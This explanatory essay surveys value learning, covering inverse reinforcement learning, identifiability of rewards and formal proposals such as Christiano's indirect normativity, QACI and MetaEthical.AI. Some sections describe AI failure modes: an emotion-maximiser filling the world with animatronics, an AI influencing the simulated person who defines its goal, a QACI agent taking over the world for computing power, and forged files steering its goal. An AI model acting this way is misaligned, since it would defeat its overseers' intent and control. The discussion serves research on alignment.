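# Inferring human preferences from a formal definition: what an AI can learn and where it can go wrong

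## What a formal definition of preference gives an AI, and what it leaves unknown

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, answers to questions, or ratings, instead of writing it all down in advance. Most research in the area concerns methods of inference, but a more awkward underlying problem is that there is no agreed account of what the system should infer. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complained that none of the existing proposals included a satisfactory definition of human values.

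Suppose an AI had a formal definition of preference, meaning a precise mathematical statement of what counts as a given person's preferences. The AI would still have to work out what the definition implies for that particular person, and it could get this wrong. People disagree about how large the error would be and how much it would matter.

### Preferences, numbers and choices

A preference is a comparison between options, such as Ann's preference for tea over coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats preferences as subjective because they belong to somebody, so Ann's preference doesn't imply that tea is better. Economists usually require a ranking to be complete and transitive. Ann's ranking is complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she prefers one option to a second and the second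 to a third, she also prefers the first to the third. For example, if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she must prefer tea to water.

Real people violate both conditions. Someone who knows which of five dishes she likes best has no need to rank the other four. If she tries 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, she cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups. She is therefore indifferent between every adjacent pair, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

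A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 5 and 0, because only the order matters. To measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 used gambles. If Ann is indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin toss between tea and water, coffee's number must be halfway between the other two, so the relative sizes of the gaps now matter as well as the order. An AI that acts under uncertainty needs this kind of function because it has to weigh a small chance of something dreadful against a good chance of something mildly pleasant.

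Life comes in sequences, though, so much of the technical literature works with a reward function, which gives each step of behaviour a number. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, offer chess as the easy case: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. A commuter's reward function is messier. It takes something off for every minute in traffic and for every steep hill, and adds a little for a view. In the standard set-up the agent pursues the long-run total

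r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

or, where chance plays a part, the average value of that total. Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a full description of what the agent does in every situation, or how likely it is to do each thing. The commuter's policy might be the motorway on dry days, back roads in the rain, and now and then the long way round by the river.

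A decision model connects the rewards to the policy. It is an assumption about how preferences turn into choices, including mistaken ones. The simplest model is perfect rationality, in which the person always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Rawat and Rust point out that such a person would in general make the same choice every time the same situation came up, but the data don't show this. Economists usually address this by assuming that people respond to things an observer can't see, such as a parcel the commuter had to drop off. Under one convenient assumption about those unseen influences, the chance of each action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the value of taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. This is the "softmax" rule. If the motorway's value is one unit higher than that of the back roads, the driver takes it about 73% of the time, and if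 it is three units higher, about 95%.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, assumes a decision model and uses it to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips and a reward function with 360 million parameters to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

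### Why nobody expected to write the values down

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that very capable agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would often conflict with people's goals, because they learn to maximise a reward signal and maximising rewards is not a human goal. He proposed a "value learner" instead. The entry *Value Learning* on the forum LessWrong quotes the core of the proposal, in which designers give the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each that depends on what the agent has experienced. The agent then picks the action with the best average score across the pool.

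Suppose an AI assistant is booking Ann's holiday. It gives a 70% probability to a utility function on which the mountains are worth 4 and the sea 0, and 30% to one on which the sea is worth 10 and the mountains 0. The expected utility is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 for the mountains and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for the sea, so the assistant books the sea, although it thinks Ann more likely prefers the mountains. That could be sensible if the numbers are right, but the choice depends on how the two utility scales compare and where the probabilities came from. Dewey acknowledged that his agents can learn an unknown utility function only if their designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. A formal definition of preference is one way to specify that evidence.

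In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) asked how to build a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. He used examples to argue against listing the values by hand. In 2001, Bill Hibbard had suggested training a simple system to recognise positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent system to produce as many of those emotions as possible. Soares replied that the best way to do that is to manufacture vast numbers of animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Patches don't help much. If the emotions must come from real humans, the system drugs them, and if drugs are forbidden, it finds another way to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres.

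Any goal that mentions only some of the things people care about leaves the others unconstrained, and a powerful search will often push those to extremes. Soares also assumes, without arguing for it, Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that human value is complex and fragile. On this view, human value does not all follow from one simple principle, and a failure along one dimension could destroy nearly everything worth having. If the thesis holds, specifying values by hand is "difficult if not impossible".

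Nobody can write down a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, but trained systems still recognise cats well. Soares hoped that an AI could learn values in a similarly indirect way, without a formal specification.

### The definition, the answer and the estimate

The number of primes below 2^(2^100) has a simple, exact definition, but nobody can write the number down because it has roughly 4 × 10^29 digits. In *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the blogger erabinov (2023) used this comparison to describe a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The proposal, an instance of indirect normativity, defines an AI's goal as whatever a specified process of reflection would conclude.

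People often confuse the definition, the answer and the estimate. The definition is the sentence that begins "let n be", the answer is the number itself, and the estimate is whatever someone currently believes about the number, which may be a single guess or a range of guesses. The estimate can improve while the definition and the answer stay the same. This happened in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026). The proof guarantees that a standard formula for counting primes agrees with n in about the first half of its digits. A year earlier, mathematicians could guarantee only a small fraction of them. Nobody knows whether n is odd or even.

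So a definition can determine whether an estimate is right without providing a method for finding the right one. We can tell that a guess of about a billion for n is wrong without knowing n's exact value. Likewise, an AI can have a definition of Ann's preferences without knowing what they are. The two claims sound similar, and it is a mistake to infer the second from the first. Rohin Shah makes the same distinction in *What is ambitious value learning?* He treats defining the behaviour we would want from an AI and computing that behaviour as separate problems, and for the first he allows "hopelessly impractical schemes", including ones that need infinite computing power.

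### What can still go wrong

Inferring Ann's preferences is harder than counting primes in one respect, because it also requires facts about Ann that the AI may not have. The definition of a prime already contains everything needed to count the primes below 2^(2^100), so only the computation remains. But Ann may never have had to choose between a job abroad and looking after her father, and her shopping records may contain nothing relevant to that choice. Shah's idealised version removes this difficulty by assuming that researchers can put a person in any simulated environment, with fake memories to match, and watch what she does, but no real system has such data.

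Even unlimited data about a person's choices may fit several different preferences. If the hilly road to work is also always the scenic one, a driver who takes it may love the view or may simply not mind hills, and another thousand trips will not show which. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. It also arises in the standard mathematical models. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that under the softmax rule, behaviour determines a unique reward function only with some extra restriction, such as fixing the reward of one reference action in every situation.

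Then the decision model may be wrong, which statisticians call misspecification. Sotala describes a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will receive the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds frequently point at the bigger pile and so get the smaller one. An AI that took them for rational choosers would conclude that they like having fewer treats. Adults provide subtler cases. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, observe that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act close to optimally, which is a poor assumption about anyone who is still learning how to do the thing in question. (Some definitions of preference have a decision model inside them. If that one is wrong, the fault lies in the definition.)

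Finally, the AI may have too little computing power. A situation described by ten continuous variables, each divided into 100 steps, has 10^20 possible states. Inverse reinforcement learning has to solve a planning problem over those states for each candidate reward function it tries. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof that, in the worst case, the computation any algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Problems with special structure can be much easier, and neural networks may help with some of them.

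All four of these would remain even with a perfect definition. The definition might also be bad, in which case better inference only gets the AI to the wrong answer more efficiently. Sotala doubts that a utility function can represent a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) questions whether preferences are an adequate stand-in for human values. A machine can also know exactly what people want without having that as its goal. Soares remarks that humans understand what natural selection "intended" sex for, yet see nothing abhorrent in contraceptives.

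### Where the views part

How serious are these limits? People who disagree about that tend to be disagreeing about one of four questions.

If the main problem is missing facts, the remedy is to watch people for longer or ask them better questions. Much of the work in economics takes this approach, using a decision model that the researcher assumes at the start. But Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that when an agent's degree of rationality is itself unknown, observing its behaviour cannot resolve the ambiguity about its preferences.

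There may also be no fact about Ann's preferences for an AI to get right, whereas an estimate of n can be right because n exists, whatever anyone believes about it. In the discussion under Shah's essay, one commenter worries that different experiences would have given the same person different values. Shah replies that anyone who believes this has a really good reason to think that the search for a "true human utility function" is doomed.

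Even if there is a correct answer, people may be unable to tell when the AI has it wrong. Soares retells an old machine-learning parable about a classifier built to find tanks hidden in woodland. It did very well on the photographs its makers had held back for testing, then failed on new ones. All the pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and all the pictures without them from a sunny one, so the system had learned to measure brightness. The test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs, so testing on them did not reveal the problem. A formal definition might offer an independent check, but only if there is some way to use it without computing the answer in full.

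According to Yudkowsky's thesis, even a slight error in the estimate could matter enormously. Shah is less worried. He says an AI with a somewhat wrong account of human mistakes would miss the true utility function but might still get close enough for the future to go very well. That depends on what "close" means. If the estimate puts a little too much weight on scenery, a commuter arrives a few minutes late. Hibbard's goal was also close, in the sense that happy people do smile, but in Soares's example an AI pursuing it could fill the world with animatronics.

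## The view that a definition fixes the right answer even if nobody can compute it

Some researchers think that a formal definition would settle the hardest conceptual part of value learning even if nobody computed what it implies. The AI would still make mistakes, but it would be making them about a question with a definite answer, and we could expect a more capable AI to make fewer of them.

### People can be wrong about what they want

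Ann tells her assistant to book a resort in the mountains. That evening she realises she mixed up two resorts, and the one she wanted is by the sea. She would be annoyed if the assistant treated her first answer as correct by definition. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, argued from cases like this that people who realise they have made an error don't want it to count as the right answer. So the correct answer to a question about preference is different from the answer a person gives, and a definition of preference should aim at the correct one.

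Nesov added that nobody could ask a human many of the important questions. A powerful AI has to compare complete strategies, which specify what to do in every possible situation and are far too big for anyone to comprehend. A question in English, such as "would you rather live abroad?", leaves out nearly all of this detail, and the person may also make an ordinary mistake in answering it. Nesov called the resulting inconsistency noise and argued that noise in a signal doesn't become part of the signal just because it is there.

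His opponent replied that whims are all we can observe, and that there may be no unique way to make them consistent. Suppose Ann prefers the mountains to the sea, the sea to the city, and the city to the mountains. Dropping any one of these preferences leaves a consistent ranking, but each of the three rankings puts a different place at the top. The opponent also asked whether Nesov believed in an ideal market price that real trading only distorts. Nesov answered that he didn't understand market prices well enough to use the analogy, and that he wasn't proposing a method for separating signal from noise.

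Nesov seems right that a mistake requires some standard to fall short of. But the mixed-up resorts are an easy case, because Ann would correct the mistake once she saw it. She may look at her circular preferences for a long time and find nothing to correct. So the argument supports distinguishing correct answers from actual ones, but it doesn't establish that every question about Ann has a correct answer. Nesov also accepted that formally defining correct answers was a big part of the problem of building a safe AI. Defining actual answers is trivial by comparison if you start from physics.

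Ideal observer theories in moral philosophy say, roughly, that an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. One worry is that a correct answer is useless if only an impossibly well-informed being could find it. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that other moral theories face many of the same difficulties, and that we often do know how such an observer would react. For example, we don't have to be omniscient to know that it would disapprove of torturing someone for fun. Similarly, Ann's assistant can be confident that no amount of reflection would make her want food poisoning on holiday, though it is much less clear what she would conclude about the job abroad and her father.

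### Preference as a set of axioms

Nesov also gave the idea a logical form. His agent reasons within an ordinary mathematical theory, such as arithmetic, and adds the names A for the action it actually takes and U for the utility that results. One set of axioms defines A, and another, which Nesov calls the agent's preference, defines U. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if A = 1, then U = 10". When its time runs out, it takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility.

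Suppose the agent has to choose between two envelopes. Envelope 1 holds £10 if 2^67 − 1 is prime and £1,000 if it isn't. Envelope 2 holds £100. The axioms for U define utility as the amount of money the agent gets. An agent that discovers that 193,707,721 divides 2^67 − 1 can prove "if A = 1, then U = 1,000", so it takes envelope 1. An agent that runs out of time before finding this factor can prove only "if A = 2, then U = 100", so it takes envelope 2. That choice is reasonable given what the agent had proved, but it is wrong because the axioms imply that envelope 1 is better.

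(There is a trap here. The agent must not prove in advance which action it will take. If it proved that A = 2, then "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000" would be true simply because its first half is false, and the agent might act on it.)

The axioms don't have to describe a program that anyone could run, so they could in principle express very complicated preferences. But Nesov's framework leaves open which axioms describe Ann. Her behaviour may not help much, because a preference between entire strategies for the world has little influence on her everyday choices, whereas an economist's utility function is reflected in what she buys.

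### Christiano's reflecting person

One way to fill the gap is to use Ann's own judgement. *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to express such a definition in exact mathematics.

His construction starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain. The basic method is to collect data on how the person responds to various inputs, then take the simplest model that fits the data. The definition places this model in a hypothetical environment with enormous resources, including computers far more powerful than any real one. The person thinks there about what is good, for a period that erabinov describes as lasting centuries. The AI's goal is whatever she eventually decides on.

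In the discussions that followed, participants took the output to be a single number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible. The person can define this number by a calculation that describes the real world, including the AI, so that its value depends on what the AI does. In principle, a piece of code could print the number if somebody ran it for a very long time.

Nobody has to run the simulation, however, because the AI only has to estimate its outcome, as with the count of primes. One critic compared the plan to dealing with global warming by building a city on the moon whose residents would work on global warming. That would be a fair complaint if the AI had to build the simulation before it could do anything. The plan appeals to designers because they don't have to finish moral philosophy before they build the AI. They can leave it to a hypothetical person with more time.

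Christiano claimed that this was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" standard, meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he wouldn't have wanted anyone to run an AI with it, but he thought an exact proposal would make it easier to state exact objections.

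He later described two weaknesses. An AI might be capable enough to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The hypothetical people would also live so differently from us that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones.

In a later design, Christiano therefore relied on people living in the real world with an AI defending them. Each person says what she wants for her own future, or delegates the question to a future person, who can delegate it again. An AI should find these people easier to predict. But suppose one of them notices that something went wrong early on. If reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different history, she would never exist, so she may prefer to say that all is well. Christiano was unsure how to handle this.

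### Locating a person through a file

Christiano's 2012 design needs a model of a brain. The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) instead describes a computer file, and the person is included as part of the world around that file. Leake and Persson developed QACI at the research organisation Orthogonal and wrote out the definition in full.

Before the AI starts, Ann's computer generates a large block of random data, perhaps a gigabyte. This is the "question", though it doesn't ask anything. Ann then spends a set period at her desk and saves an answer. The definition uses the random block as a kind of address for finding her, and then considers what she would have written if the block had contained a real question. It works roughly like this:

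1. Consider all the universes that a certain idealised quantum computer could simulate, giving more weight to those with simpler starting conditions.
2. Look for the random block in each of them. This takes a pair of programs, one that separates the block from the rest of the world and one that puts the two back together. Simpler and faster programs get more weight.
3. Replace the block with a real question of the same length, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions, and let that world run forward.
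4. Find Ann's answer in the future of that world. It has to carry a signature, which is a long code computed from the answer and the question together, so that a reply to something else won't match.
5. Read the answer as mathematics. It should give every available action a score between 0 and 1. The text "1+2" evaluates to 3, whereas "hello" evaluates to nothing and drops out.

The AI then takes the action it expects to score highest. Ann doesn't have to solve ethics in one sitting, because her answer can be a formula that passes her notes and a new question to another hypothetical version of her, who can do the same. A few hours at a desk could therefore stand in for a very long period of reflection.

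The designers need only the random block and two large sets of observations, one collected before they generate the block and one after, to help identify the right world. They don't need a brain scan. But the definition refers to the entire history of the universe, which nobody can compute. Leake, in *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, replies that people already make sensible guesses about questions like that. For example, calculating exactly what a boy in the room is thinking would require starting at the beginning of the universe, but people can still guess that he is more likely to be thinking about his father than about the pope's uncle.

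Like Shah, Leake separates the problem of writing the right definition from the problem of working out what it implies. Leake adds that people can work on either problem while assuming the other is solved, but shouldn't keep switching between them in the middle of an argument.

### Reading values from a brain

June Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, takes nearly the opposite approach to QACI by looking directly inside the brain. As Ku explains in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, the definition assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. These huge assumptions are meant to leave only engineering problems once the philosophical ones are solved.

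Given such a model, the AI looks for the decision algorithm that each brain implements, which has to match the structure of cause and effect in the brain. Under the definition, a candidate algorithm is better if it describes the person's behaviour briefly and interprets her charitably, which in philosophy usually means treating her as reasonable where possible. The AI then works out what her thoughts are about. Her simplest thoughts refer to her own sensory experiences, and more complex ones combine these through logic and causation, as in "whatever causes this smell of coffee".

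The result includes more than Ann's current desires. People also use standards to decide what to value or how to make decisions, and Ku's definition follows those standards to their conclusions. If Ann dislikes a colleague because of his accent, but the standards she applies when she reflects imply that accents are irrelevant, the definition follows those standards rather than her dislike.

Ku considers this better than Christiano's proposal to simulate a whole person, because she would bring all her biases with her. She might also stagnate, or her strange circumstances might drive her subtly insane. One commenter preferred Christiano's design because it takes fewer positions on what morality is. A simulated person can change her mind about moral philosophy during her centuries of reflection, but Ku's definition has to get at least some of it right from the start. Ku would like the theory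 to eventually be able to correct itself.

A second commenter asked why the AI shouldn't just infer preferences from all sorts of data about people. Ku answered that in practice it would, using approximations and rules of thumb, but that it needs an accurate concept of what these approximate. This may be the best short argument for having a definition. Suppose Ann's assistant has two estimates, one based on her diary and one on her bank statements. It has no grounds for calling either more accurate unless it has some idea of what both are estimates of.

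### Can the AI influence the person who sets its goal?

Wei Dai objected that Christiano's construction gives the AI a reason to influence the simulated person, because the AI wants to make a number large and she determines how that number is calculated. The AI can't send her a message, because she is hypothetical, but she has a vast computer and good reason to predict what the AI will do. If she predicts correctly, the AI's decisions affect her predictions and, through them, what she writes. The AI might then choose to behave in whatever way would lead her to write a goal that is easy to satisfy. Dai thought this was a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole.

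Nesov replied that the AI cannot control a program that takes no input from it. Proposals for containing a dangerous AI often put the AI in a box, but here the simulated person is in the box and the AI has to stay outside, so the program should take no input and should not run a copy of the AI. Christiano, however, expected the person to let the AI in once she was powerful enough, because that is how she would control it. Nesov then said that the AI should affect how much utility there is but must not affect the simulated researchers while they are deciding what utility means. Dai suspected that Christiano would regard this as a safety rule that the researchers might drop once they understood enough theory.

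QACI uses a similar defence. According to Leake, the program that defines the scores is deterministic and ignores all input, so the AI can't steer its true result. Ann's answer amounts to a fixed table of scores, and the AI can only pick an action from it. This stops the AI from influencing the scores directly, but the hypothetical Ann could still predict the AI and let the prediction affect her table, so much still depends on her restraint.

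Another problem is that an AI of this kind has only one goal, to find a high-scoring action. Leake accepts that it would take over the world to get more computing power if it could, and therefore wants its designers to confine it so strictly that its chosen action is its only useful way of affecting anything.

### Pointing at the wrong thing

A definition can be exact and still refer to the wrong object. Christiano discussed this danger in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), a few months before he published his own construction. He considers attempts to define a person as the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour. A synapse-by-synapse description of a brain would take roughly hundreds of trillions of bits. If the universe is deterministic and has simple laws, it might take fewer bits to describe the whole universe and then specify where the person is in it. The shortest program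 would then be a description of physics, and we would have learned nothing about the person in particular.

The problem gets worse if a civilisation with far more computing power is simulating Ann's world. The definition might locate the simulated Ann, and the simulators could then choose the AI's goal by altering her surroundings or her answers without her noticing. Christiano suggests that changing the measure of simplicity might solve one or another of these problems, but that they don't appear to have a general solution.

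QACI searches for a file, so it faces the same threat from forged files. Nobody will produce Ann's random gigabyte by accident, but anyone who has seen it can copy it, put it in another world and write the reply. Leake and Persson therefore designed the search to favour the matching files closest in time, and they require the second set of observations to come after the question. They say they are relying for now on the observations being distinctive enough.

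How much forgery could the scheme tolerate? Suppose the scores are a weighted average over the files that the definition finds. The real Ann gives a helpful action 0.8 and a harmful one 0.3, while the forger gives them 0 and 1. If the forgeries have 10% of the weight, the helpful action wins by 0.72 to 0.37. If they have 50%, the harmful action wins by 0.65 to 0.40. The balance tips when forgeries reach one third of the weight. (Leake and Persson aren't sure that they want a simple average. They also consider a bargaining rule that would make it harder for one set of scores to threaten another.)

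The worry about Ku's approach is that a brain may not determine what its own desires are about. A commenter on Ku's talk gave the example of a thermostat whose metal spring opens and closes a switch. You can't say what temperature the thermostat is "trying" to reach until you know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku responds that people can refer to external things because they reason, inside their brains, about what causes their experiences. That answer is plausible for Ann, who can think about what is making the room cold, but it makes the definition depend on a theory of meaning that philosophers dispute.

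### When reflection goes wrong

Even if the definition finds the right person, her reflection could go badly. erabinov points out that the designers have to make choices that look technical but affect the moral outcome. For example, they have to decide whether the simulated Ann gets hungry. Hunger makes her less generous and less clear-headed, but if she never feels it, she may lose some of her sympathy for people who do. The designers also have to decide how long she reflects. Hardly anyone has intuitions about whether a simulation should run for 300 years or 3,000, even though people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years.

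Errors in QACI also accumulate across rounds. In one round, a truck might hit Ann before she answers. In another, she might drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and type something that happens to be valid mathematics. If each round has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance of getting through a million rounds without an accident is only about 37%. A possible remedy is to ask a thousand slightly different questions each time and discard garbled or missing answers. That should handle accidents like these, but it wouldn't help if all thousand versions of Ann fell for the same bad idea.

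*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes one way this could happen. Some possible futures are terrible but would pass every test we would think to apply, and would draw us in if we inspected them. An unconstrained search will eventually find some of these. The post gives the search in Christiano's construction as an example of such a search. The danger seems greatest if the simulated Ann spends her centuries looking through possible futures for the most appealing one. It is smaller if she mostly works out principles, or considers only modest changes to a world she understands, but the basic definition doesn't require her to be this careful.

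These examples also raise a philosophical problem. If we can see from the outside that a reflecting person might become "twisted", we already have some idea of a right answer that her reflection could miss, so her conclusion can't be what we mean by the right answer. One response is to keep adding checks to the definition for each kind of failure we can describe. Another is to ask less of the definition. On Dai's reading of Christiano, the simulated people only need to produce a goal that causes the AI to turn itself into a safer one, rather than write down our actual values.

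## The view that choices reveal preferences once the decision rule is known

Economists have spent decades inferring people's preferences from their choices, without needing to simulate anyone. Their method, structural econometrics, is much like inverse reinforcement learning, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields use nearly the same equations. On this view, if we know how a person decides, their choices reveal much of what they want.

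A record of Ann's past behaviour is enough to predict what she will do in familiar circumstances, but knowing her preferences helps when circumstances change. Denmark, for example, has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and because those taxes hardly varied, past records contain little about how Danes would behave under lower taxes. Rawat and Rust describe a team of economists who estimated what Danish drivers wanted from their cars and then simulated other tax rates. The team found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on fuel, would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions.

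### Running the softmax rule backwards

Written out in full, the softmax rule gives the chance that a person in situation s takes action a as

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

where Q is the value of an action, as before, and the sum runs over every action b open to her. The number σ measures how strongly influences the observer can't see affect her choice. If σ is close to 0, she almost always takes the best action, and if σ is very large, she chooses nearly at random.

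Dividing the chance of one action by the chance of another and taking the logarithm gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = σ log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)).

If σ is 1 and a commuter takes the motorway on 88 mornings out of 100 and the back roads on the other 12, the motorway is worth log(88/12), or about 2 units, more to her. Her inconsistency is useful here. If she took the motorway every single morning, we would know that she preferred it but not by how much. (The observer has to know σ, because doubling σ and every reward together would leave her behaviour unchanged.)

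Q still combines immediate reward with future value. It equals r(s,a) + β E[V(s′)], where r is the immediate reward, β is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation, V(s′) is the value of being in it, and E is the average over the situations the action might lead to. The commuter may like the motorway itself, or she may like arriving early, and her choices reveal only the sum of the two.

### What the Google Maps study recovered

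*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the method to the world's roads, treating them as a network of about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, with turns as the actions. A recommended route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's actual route exactly. Recommending the fastest route succeeded on 38.9% of car trips worldwide. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%. The learned reward function raised it to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 16%, or about seven percentage points. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in a smaller set of cities, the rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

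These gains in predicting routes are real and hold on trips that the system had not trained on, but a reward function can predict routes well without describing what anyone likes. For example, one road in Nottingham has a gate that is never closed, and the map data wrongly marked it as private. Drivers went through anyway, so the system gave that stretch a large positive reward, which compensates for the map error and doesn't show that drivers like the road. The researchers acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect travellers' true preferences, even after they have removed many odd or inefficient trips. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some drivers were presumably following Google's directions rather than their own preferences.

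The study also compared several decision rules. In the test cities, a model in which drivers consider every possible route matched 50.1% of car trips. A model in which they consider every option only for the next few turns, and assume the best route after that, matched 50.3%. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way. That seems plausible, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence for it.

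### What perfect data leave open

Suppose we have watched someone forever, so we know the exact chance of each action in each situation. We also know σ and β, how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and that she follows the softmax rule. Can we work out her rewards?

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that we can't, and showed exactly how much is missing. Under the softmax rule, the value of being in situation s is V(s) = σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ). The bottom of the softmax fraction is therefore exp(V(s)/σ), and the rule becomes

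π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ).

Taking logarithms and replacing Q with its two parts gives

σ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s′)] − V(s),

which we can rearrange as

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′)].

We know everything on the right side of the formula except V. If we knew V, we could calculate the rewards. But Cao and colleagues show that if we replace V with any function U, the formula gives a reward function that leads to exactly the behaviour we observed.

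To see why, we have to check that someone with this new reward function would assign the value U(s) to each situation. Suppose her true value exceeds U somewhere, and consider the situation where it does so by the most. Any excess there comes from excesses in the situations that might follow, and the discount multiplies those by β. So the largest excess is at most β times itself, which is impossible for a positive number because β is less than 1. The same argument rules out a shortfall. Her values are therefore U, and her choices are the ones we saw.

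Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 situations and 4 actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find. The probabilities of the 4 actions in each situation must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 3 independent numbers per situation, or 300 in all. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each situation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions, where behaviour still leaves one unknown per situation and doesn't constrain the rewards of actions the person has no chance of taking.

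An extreme choice is to set U to 0 everywhere. The reward for each action is then σ log π(a|s), which makes the person look as if she cared only about the present. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial estimate fits her behaviour perfectly, however much she thinks about the future.

### The ferry

Ann lives on the mainland, A. At each step she can stay, for a reward of 0, or take a one-way ferry to an island, B. The crossing is unpleasant and gives a reward of −1. Once on the island, she gets a reward of 0 at every step and has no further choices. The discount factor is 0.9.

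Staying forever is worth 0 and going is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, so a perfectly rational Ann stays at home. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, she takes the ferry about 11% of the times she could.

If we replace V with U and write v(s) for V(s) − U(s), the new reward is

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[v(s′)] − v(s).

This is called potential shaping. Let v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 5. The reward for staying at A is 0. The reward for taking the ferry is now −1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 3.5, and the reward for each step on the island is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5.

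Under the new reward function, the woman loves the crossing and finds the island slightly dreary. An endless stay there is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, so going is worth 3.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −1, as before. She still stays at home if she is perfectly rational, and still takes the ferry about 11% of the time if she follows the softmax rule. We therefore couldn't learn whether she likes the crossing from her choices, however long we watched her.

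Then the ferry company changes the route, and the boat brings its passengers straight back to the mainland. If Ann dislikes the crossing, she should stay, because going now gives her a reward of −1. If she loves it, she should go every time, for a reward of 3.5. Under the softmax rule, the chance that she goes is 27% if she dislikes the crossing and 97% if she loves it. If she dislikes it but the assistant has inferred that she loves it, the assistant will keep booking the trip. Over an endless series of trips she would lose 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 units of reward, even though the assistant had predicted her earlier behaviour perfectly.

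Some predictions hold despite the ambiguity. If the original one-way fare rises enough to lower Ann's reward for going by 1 unit, both reward functions predict the same new behaviour, because the drop is the same whether or not she likes boats. Their predictions can differ when a change affects where actions lead. Rawat and Rust note that important kinds of "what if" questions have a definite answer even when the rewards can't be uniquely determined, so an assistant may not need to know everything about Ann to help her with a particular decision.

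### Different data, different gaps

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what each common kind of evidence leaves open, assuming unlimited amounts of it. Some of the evidence consists of comparisons between complete sequences of situations and actions ("histories") or between short fragments of them.

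| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| Softmax choices in every situation | Potential shaping, and how a reward divides among chance outcomes |
| Softmax comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping that treats all starting situations alike, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
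| Choices between gambles over complete histories | The same, and the overall scale of the rewards |
| Softmax comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

In the ferry example, we could ask Ann to compare a single crossing with a single step at home, ignoring whatever comes next. She would favour the crossing 27% of the time under one reward function and 97% of the time under the other, so we would soon know which was hers. Asking her to compare whole lives that begin on the mainland wouldn't help, because a life in which she takes the ferry at once is worth −1 under both.

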